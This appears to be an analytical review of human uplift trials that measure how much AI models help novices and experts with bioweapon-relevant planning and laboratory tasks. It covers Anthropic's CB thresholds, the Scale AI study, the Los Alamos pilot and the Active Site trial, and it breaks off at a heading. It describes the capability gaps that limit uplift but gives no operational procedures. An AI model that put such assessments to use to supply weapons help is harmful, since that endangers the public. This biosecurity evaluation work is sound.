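In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trials for the six other developers it assessed, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models.

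Groups this small give imprecise results. If scores typically varied by 20 percentage points from person to person, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of nine would extend about 20 points in either direction. The ratio would also be unreliable because it depends on the control group's score. If people with AI averaged 60%, the ratio would be 3.3 if the control group happened to score 18% and 1.9 if it scored 32%. Applying Anthropic's fivefold threshold for significant additional risk required a more precise measurement than this, even if the marking scheme and score range had been published.

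Ho and Berg still think Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training. Anthropic based the decision partly on continued improvements in the model's knowledge, not on the trial alone.

The trials of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 involved 33 people with much more training. They also used a version without safeguards, this time with search and research tools.

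According to *Section 2*, volunteers with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors on the virus procedure, compared with 5.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those with the newer Opus 4.6. It would be surprising if Opus 4.6 were less helpful than its predecessor, so the 1.0-error difference between them may reflect differences between the volunteers. Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.5 was only slightly larger, at 1.3 errors.

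In a second trial, Anthropic asked people with PhDs in biology to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack. All of their scenarios had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced as an agent, but experts consistently constructed largely feasible ones. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

The thresholds these trials inform are worded loosely. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covered significant help to stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams, in making new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Neither definition quantifies "significantly". Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such actors significant help by making them more productive.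 It judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2 because experts found it weak at tasks that required new approaches.

That judgement became harder with later models. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. In June, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged it to be below CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". After Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments.

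### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains among novices. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluates models, ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers. Earlier trials had usually tested one model at a time, but these volunteers could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

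The study had two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, typically one each, under one condition. The eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's agent tasks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

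Zhang and colleagues put novices' adjusted accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. They also report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is probably an odds ratio. They label the interval as one, and the percentages imply that accuracy rose about 3.5-fold and the odds of a correct answer about fourfold. The gain is large on either measure, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

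The results varied between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +23 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +31 points |
| Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 points |

The virology test has the highest ratio in the table, partly because its control group did little better than guessing. Fragment Design has by far the largest difference.

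Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which AI didn't help. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper behind the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding information, and someone who already had the right paper would gain less. RAND's most successful team also benefited from reading the literature. But only about 15 people did the long task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of its instructions, so this explanation still needs testing.

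Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison was unequal because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90. The experts also worked without AI, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI would outperform an expert with AI.

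The study has other weaknesses. Ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, so the results may not apply to novices in general. Some volunteers already had experience evaluating language models or writing instructions for them. All the volunteers knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort. The researchers logged model use on their own platform but couldn't completely rule out that volunteers in the control group used a model elsewhere. A few volunteers found questions from two of the public tests online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data early on one of the tests.

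Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the volunteers with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around safeguards. This figure comes from software that classified their written comments, and some volunteers may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The same software recorded model refusals for 22% of the control volunteers, who weren't supposed to be using models, so its classifications should be treated with caution. The volunteers were also working on test questions, which may look less suspicious to a model than a request for help building a weapon.

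### When the model does better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone outscored novices who had help from models. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices could have done better by copying a good model's answers, but they often checked the answers, compared several models and then chose a worse one.

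Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the volunteers with AI tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave conflicting answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who can't recognise a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many subjects. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on its questions, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended tasks. But this was one of the tests whose questions volunteers had found online, and the study used only 18 questions from it, so the result is weak evidence that the novices added anything.

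These results strengthen Vaccaro and colleagues' case for including a condition in which the AI works alone. Without one, researchers could mistake poor use of a capable model for a weak model. If people are using a capable model poorly, uplift could grow without any new model as they learn when to trust the ones they have.

### What a better plan shows about hazard

An on-screen trial doesn't test whether a plan would have worked. Researchers can grade test answers against an answer key, but for plans and procedures they rely on the opinions of experts, who sometimes make mistakes.

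Suppose 2% of the control group's plans would work, and graders approve 90% of the workable plans but also 10% of the unworkable ones. They would then approve 11.6% of the group's plans, and only about one in six of those would work.

If AI doubled the share of workable plans to 4%, the graders would approve 13.2% of all plans. The twofold uplift would look like a 14% improvement, which only a very large trial could detect. If AI instead made bad plans more convincing, so that graders wrongly approved 20% of them, the approval rate would rise to 21.4%. The trial would then show an apparent uplift of about 1.8-fold, even though the share of workable plans had not changed.

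Both errors are plausible. In the Scale AI study, answers written with AI were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, which could make a flawed procedure look thorough. Graders could also use these differences to guess who had used a model, even if nobody told them. In RAND's trial, scores fell by more than half a point on average after the experts discussed the plans, more than twice the difference between teams with and without a model. RAND's highest-scoring plan was never discussed this way, and losing half a point would have put it in second place.

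Volunteers also misjudge their own work. In the Scale AI study, volunteers with AI scored only about 45% on average when they said they were 100% confident. The control group scored about 35% at the same confidence. A would-be attacker would have the same difficulty telling a sound procedure from a flawed one, and wouldn't have a panel of experts to consult.

Average scores can also hide changes in the chance of complete success. If critical errors were scattered at random among the procedures in Anthropic's virus trial, about 0.1% of procedures would have none when the average was 6.6 errors, and about 1.4% would have none when the average was 4.3. The chance of an error-free procedure would be ten times higher, but in a trial with a few dozen people there would probably be none in either case.

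An error on paper isn't always fatal, though, because someone may notice and correct it at the bench.

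## Human uplift trials in the laboratory

In a laboratory trial, volunteers carry out a plan and researchers measure what they make, so graders don't have to guess whether the plan would work. These trials are slow to run, and very few exist. Before the 2025 trial, the hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues could find were tiny, short or both.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure: getting bacteria to take up a ring of DNA and then make proinsulin, from which the body produces insulin. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five had only the internet. The procedure took about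 three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all the steps over three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. The pilot's criterion for success was that an instrument detected proinsulin in the final sample, and only three people with ChatGPT and two without it met that criterion. One other person in each group finished every step but produced no detectable proinsulin.

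These differences could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT had no effect, its group would still have at least three of the five confirmed successes half the time. With five people in each group, the ChatGPT group needed at least four more successes than the control group for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two people in the control group succeeded, so the difference would not have been significant even if everyone in the ChatGPT group had succeeded.

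The pilot also can't show what a novice could do alone, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck. If most of the control group can finish a procedure, AI has little room to improve the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues recognise both problems and suggest making future tasks harder, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples.

The most useful results came from watching people work. In early sessions, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing for statistical significance, because volunteers differ so much in aptitude and motivation. But those differences are a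 good reason to recruit more volunteers and assign them at random. Describing mistakes can suggest how AI helps or hinders people, but a government deciding on safeguards also needs to know the size of the effect.

Los Alamos National Laboratory says in its summary that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. The paper claims only that its results are consistent with uplift, and a study of ten people can't support a stronger claim.

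### How the Active Site trial worked

The much larger trial by Hong and colleagues ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Volunteers could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most of the 153 volunteers were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They averaged about 115 on a nonverbal reasoning test with a general average of 100. The "novices" were therefore mostly able students without bench training, and they may have done better than a random group of adults.

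All the volunteers had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI and 76 to have only the internet. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions and received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including new ones released during the trial. The models ran without the classifiers that guard against dangerous use. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools on the group's devices. Neither group could email anyone, post questions online or study the topics outside the sessions. Four people in the control group later reported using AI once or occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusions.

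The volunteers attempted five tasks:

- **Micropipetting:** measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately.
- **Cell culture:** thawing human cells and keeping them healthy and growing through three transfers to new containers.
- **Molecular cloning:** choosing from supplied pieces of DNA and joining them into two rings with exactly the right sequences.
- **Virus production:** using cells to make a required quantity of a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself.
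- **RNA quantification:** measuring the amount of RNA in a sample to within a factor of two.

Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core of the workflow, and their main outcome was success at all three. For safety, they used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. The volunteers received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

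The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Volunteers labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together. The volunteers knew whether they had AI, as in the Scale AI study.

The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and their full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They later changed some standards. After the trial, for example, they cut the required quantity of virus to a fifth, because the small amounts of DNA they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They made this change before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group.

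These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### What the volunteers achieved

Four people in the AI group and five in the control group achieved the main outcome. The table gives the success rates that Active Site reports for each task, with the ratios and 95% confidence intervals from the full paper.

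| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

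The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes a ratio of 1 (no effect). Cell culture came closest to a significant result (p = 0.059).

That figure covers all 153 people, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. A second analysis covers only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 in each group. Among them, 79.7% of the people with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025). Only the second result is significant by the usual standard, but the ratio of the success rates hardly changed, from 1.25 to 1.28.

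The full analysis is safer to rely on, because excluding people can make the groups less comparable if AI affects who gives up. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the added risk of false positives. A strict adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither analysis reached. They also tested only whether AI helped participants, and testing whether it hindered them as well would roughly double these p-values.

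Other measurements also suggest that AI helped with cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the other group. AI therefore probably gave a modest benefit on this task, though this is not firmly established.

The apparent gain in virus production is harder to interpret, because volunteers had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt it. Among those who did, 14 of 53 with AI (26%) and 9 of 42 without it (21%) produced enough virus, which lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from AI helping more people reach the task, some of them earlier.

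Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at cloning and success at virus production were unrelated, about four of the 153 volunteers would have done both, but nine did. Some volunteers were probably better at all the tasks, which would also explain why those with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on which group a few people happened to be in. Active Site also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

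### Progress through the steps

An all-or-nothing outcome treats someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks, all except micropipetting, into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 steps, all except the final step of cloning. Active Site's shorter summary gives the count as 16 of 17.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which used only the furthest step each person reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

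The result also depends on how researchers define each step. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone that Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, but the AI group did better in the step-by-step analysis, which applied a lower standard to the same measurement. The milestone was a poor measure of partial progress, since 14 people in the AI group met the final target but only ten met the milestone.

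Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who get further may eventually finish. This is plausible for someone with more than eight weeks, especially if AI mainly saves time. But the final cloning step was the one where the AI group fell behind, so getting further didn't always lead to finishing. Only a longer trial could show how many people would have finished with more time.

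### Combining the tasks

So few people completed the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five. They did this after seeing the data, using a statistical model that can be written in outline as:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \beta_j x_i + s_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that person $i$ succeeds at task $j$, $\alpha_j$ measures how easy the task is, and $s_i$ measures the person's skill. $x_i$ is 1 for someone with AI and 0 for someone without it, so $\beta_j$ is the effect of AI on that task. In the model, the five effects vary around a shared average, so evidence that AI helps with cell culture also raises the estimate for cloning.

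Under this model, AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the multiplier is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The range in Active Site's summary comes from this second interval.

The statistical model estimated an apparent benefit for the core tasks, although the observed ratio of 0.79 suggested a disadvantage. The nine successes provided very little information, so the estimate relied much more on results from cell culture and the other tasks. This is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with most laboratory work. But it could mislead if AI helps with some tasks and hinders others, since people had to succeed at cloning to complete the core tasks.

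Hong and colleagues tried four versions of the model and got broadly similar combined estimates, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice. The result is still weaker evidence than one from an analysis planned in advance. By coincidence, 2.62 is the upper limit both for completing all three core tasks in the direct comparison and for a typical single task in the combined analysis.

### What the trial could detect

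Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. The researchers planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, which required about 75 people in each group. They recruited enough people, but far fewer succeeded than the plan assumed.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
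|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planned figures came from pilot simulations, which badly underestimated how hard cloning and virus production would be for novices. The simulations also predicted that AI would help most with cloning and least with cell culture, the reverse of what happened. Hong and colleagues describe the control group's success at cell culture as much higher than anticipated, but it was close to the 53% in their plan.

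With only five successes in the control group, the AI group needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. That is about 17% of its members, or about two and a half times the control group's rate. Ten successes, twice as many as in the control group, would not have been enough.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17.5%, the chance was 73%. At the success rates they observed, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

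The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means that AI could have cut novices' success to about a quarter or raised it more than 2.5-fold, so the result doesn't show that AI had no effect. A doubling is within that range and would matter if many people attempted the work.

But the trial's results make very large effects unlikely. Its planners expected AI to add almost 22 percentage points to the success rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. A fivefold increase would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group, and there were four. The trial had well over a 95% chance of detecting an increase that large, so for a fivefold effect it meets the standard Vaccaro and colleagues proposed.

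The success rates are also useful. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13% under the trial's conditions. Five people without AI completed the core tasks using only the internet and a well-equipped laboratory, so a novice didn't need AI to succeed. As METR (2026) notes in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, experts had previously disagreed about how much novices could do, and researchers can now compare the results of later trials with this baseline.

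### What the design left out

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to use DNA from their own cloning. The cloning task was simpler than much real cloning, and Active Site says its virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Completing the core tasks therefore doesn't show that someone could make a dangerous virus.

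Other features made the work harder. The volunteers had 156 hours in the laboratory, couldn't ask another person for advice and weren't allowed to study at home. Someone with a private laboratory and a year to work would have none of these limits. The researchers can't say whether the obstacles they removed mattered more than the ones they added, so neither 5.2% nor 6.6% is an estimate of a novice's real chance of success.

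The trial also provides little evidence about people with training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture. But nobody in the trial had much experience, and comparing small subgroups requires even more people than comparing the two main groups. The sceptics' prediction that trained biologists would gain more from the same advice therefore remains untested.

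The models used in the trial are now old. Volunteers had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days, so they mostly relied on earlier models. The trial also didn't provide AI tools built specifically for biology, which Hong and colleagues say can reduce errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute still expected only a small rise, to 7% of the AI group, in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

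### Other laboratory evidence

Britain's AI Security Institute has run its own laboratory studies but has published very little about them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute doesn't give the number of volunteers or a control group's results, so outsiders can't calculate the uplift.

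The link between use and success may mean that the model helped, but people whose experiments are going well also have more reason to keep asking questions. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

AISI also reports an on-screen trial in which AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its marking scheme, but those tests don't show that the people who wrote protocols with AI could have carried them out.

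As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models, or any laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists. Active Site plans to repeat its trial and thinks the method could be extended to PhD students, chemical synthesis and specialised biological design tools.

A trial with trained biologists would need harder tasks, or a measure other than success, such as how much time AI saves. Many such biologists could probably complete cell culture and cloning without AI, which would leave as little room for improvement as the Los Alamos procedure did.

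## Why the laboratory results fell short of the test scores

Before the Active Site trial, leading models had outscored experts on written tests of virology and laboratory procedures, and Hong and colleagues chose which models to offer partly based on such scores. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% for the AI group and 6.6% for the control group. An explanation has to cover both why so few people succeeded in either group and why AI didn't give its users the expected advantage.

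### Five explanations

Each of the main explanations predicts something different about the trial's records.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Novices lacked manual skill | People with a correct plan still fail at the bench, and AI helps least with the most hands-on tasks |
| The models gave wrong advice | People arrive at the bench with a bad plan, and better models do better on the same questions |
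| Novices couldn't ask well or spot errors | A model does worse with a novice's question than with an expert's, and novices act on bad answers |
| The written tests measured something else | Models fail at steps that the tests leave out |
| The trial was too small or too short | The results are compatible with a useful benefit, and people are still making progress when time runs out |

More than one of these can be true, and the main obstacle may differ from task to task.

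The size of the trial can explain why it didn't detect a modest benefit, but not why only four of 77 people with AI finished. A larger trial would have measured that success rate more precisely without raising it. More time might have raised it, since people with AI tended to get further through most tasks.

### How the volunteers used the models

People in the AI group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more often than any single website, so a general lack of interest in AI doesn't explain the result. But use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. A photograph of a dish of cells could show a model details that a novice wouldn't think to describe. METR suspects that images might have helped with troubleshooting but says it would need more data to know.

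Only cell culture had enough successes to analyse whether people who used the models more did better. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), and uploading more images with 0.95 times the odds (0.59 to 1.52). These results don't settle whether the models helped, because both intervals include no association, and because people who run into trouble may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

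Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile handling, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better than text does. This fits the idea that novices lacked manual skill. However, volunteers divided their time among several models, so YouTube could be more helpful than each one without being more helpful than all of them together.

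Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the changes in opinion to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work.

Cell culture depends heavily on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, and the models gave volunteers usable step-by-step instructions for it. Cloning begins with deciding which pieces of DNA to join and how, a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer, but the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. If a lack of manual skill were the main reason that AI didn't help, AI should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture, but the results suggest the opposite.

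Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control group did, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

### The reanalysis of the cloning task

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at these records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). The team reconstructed what each volunteer had done and read the conversations with the models. They concentrated on one decision in the cloning task, where volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, along with a suitable method for joining them. The team picked this step because everything afterwards depended on it, a model with enough information should have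 been able to answer correctly, and laboratory notebooks recorded what people chose.

Choosing the right materials was harder than the original analysis suggested. It counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones, yet only 12 went on to make both products, so most of the failures seemed to happen during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the results using the pieces and method each person used in their last attempt.

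| What happened to the 77 people with AI | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but didn't succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Just over half of the people who requested materials (31 of 60) ended with a plan that couldn't have worked, however well they carried it out. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The laboratory success rate would have been 12 of 56 (21%) under the original count.

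Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and their summary chart shows that the advice became more accurate between the two. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written prompts. This connects two of the explanations, because a novice's vague question made a wrong answer more likely, and the novice was then poorly equipped to notice the mistake.

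Written tests may overstate how well a model performs in a laboratory because they provide the relevant details all at once, while someone working there may provide them bit by bit. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes experiments in which models did much worse when researchers spread the same information over several messages. Accuracy fell by up to 33% for newer models, compared with 39% for older ones. The experiments used simulated users and tasks such as programming and mathematics, so the loss in laboratory conversations could be larger or smaller.

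The recount covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether people with AI chose their DNA better or worse than people using only the internet. The earlier finding that both groups requested correct materials equally often doesn't settle this, because it relied on the lenient count. The figures also don't show how many of the 27 people who used the wrong pieces were following a model's advice.

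Counting only the last attempt may also make manual skill look less important than it was. Someone could have chosen the right pieces, ruined the experiment through poor handling, blamed the choice of pieces and switched to others. That person would count as having a bad plan. And the 29 people with a workable plan were probably more capable than average, so others given the same plan might have succeeded less than 41% of the time.

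### What this means for tacit knowledge

The 29 volunteers with a workable plan come closest to showing how novices do with correct advice, although they may still have received bad advice about later steps. Most of them failed, so a workable plan wasn't enough. But 41% succeeded, which is a high rate for people with almost no laboratory experience, and it suggests that many novices can learn the manual part of cloning without a teacher.

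SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues more broadly that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection. The trial supports part of this, since more than half of the control group managed cell culture without a mentor or AI, though with harmless materials. But Rodriguez and colleagues examined the step where they most expected a model to be useful, so the recount doesn't show what stopped people in virus production.

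Tacit knowledge therefore can't fully explain the trial's result, and it may not have been the main reason for the cloning results. It could still be the main barrier elsewhere.

### Why better advice may not be enough

Correcting the models' mistakes in cloning could have changed the main result. Fourteen people with AI produced enough virus, and four of them also succeeded at cloning and so completed the core tasks. If perfect advice had got the other ten through cloning and changed nothing else, 14 of 77 people (18%) would have finished. That is almost three times the control group's rate, and the difference would have been statistically significant. Better cloning advice alone could not have achieved more than this, and most of the group would still have failed.

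Newer models have plausibly stopped making many of the old mistakes. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. The effects that disappeared were mostly failures of capability, such as inventing references. However, the study tested what models write and did not measure what people achieve with it.

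Newer models still make many mistakes in cloning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 50 requests based on real laboratory notebooks. Each system had to write a complete plan, which a simulator carried out. The best, GPT-6 Astra, produced a working plan in 27% of its attempts. Many of the failed plans were largely correct but contained a few bad decisions, often ones that a molecular biologist would ordinarily have anticipated.

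This is consistent with the reanalysis, because the trial used a simplified cloning task, which a model could solve reliably while failing at harder ones. But it means novices can't assume a 2026 model's cloning plan will work.

With ten attempts at each request, Astra produced at least one working plan for 36 of the 50. An expert might be able to pick out the working plan, but a novice would probably have to try several in the lab. Volunteers in the trial could send their products for sequencing and learn within a day whether they had made the right product, but after a failure they still had to work out whether the plan or their own handling was to blame.

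Models also struggle to choose the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five systems the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics. (FutureHouse's LAB-Bench is a different test.) The systems interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the two best met only about 41% of the grading criteria. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An expert could easily give such a hint, but a novice may not know what to point out.

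### A similar gap among software developers

Test scores and real results can diverge even when the work involves no manual skill. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and expected most of them to take an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

Dubach (2026) reports that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. AI looked more capable in tests. On METR's agent tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, succeeded about half the time at jobs that take a skilled person an hour.

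These developers knew their field and their projects well, so neither poor manual skill nor ignorance of the subject can explain the gap. This makes it more plausible that tests overstate how useful a model will be in actual work, in biology as well as in programming. The developers' mistaken belief also shows that people can badly misjudge what helps them, which is a reason to be cautious about the laboratory volunteers' ratings of YouTube and the models.

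METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* that it included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

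METR considers these estimates unreliable, as it explains in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the developer held back those three tasks, the trial would find no saving.

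According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The original slowdown is therefore evidence only about the tools of early 2025. The Active Site trial's result may be out of date too, and later biology trials may also find it harder to recruit people willing to go without AI for weeks.

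A trial that compares two models doesn't need a group without AI. In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them all to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design measures the gain from a newer model, but not how either model compares with no AI.

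### Correlates of uplift

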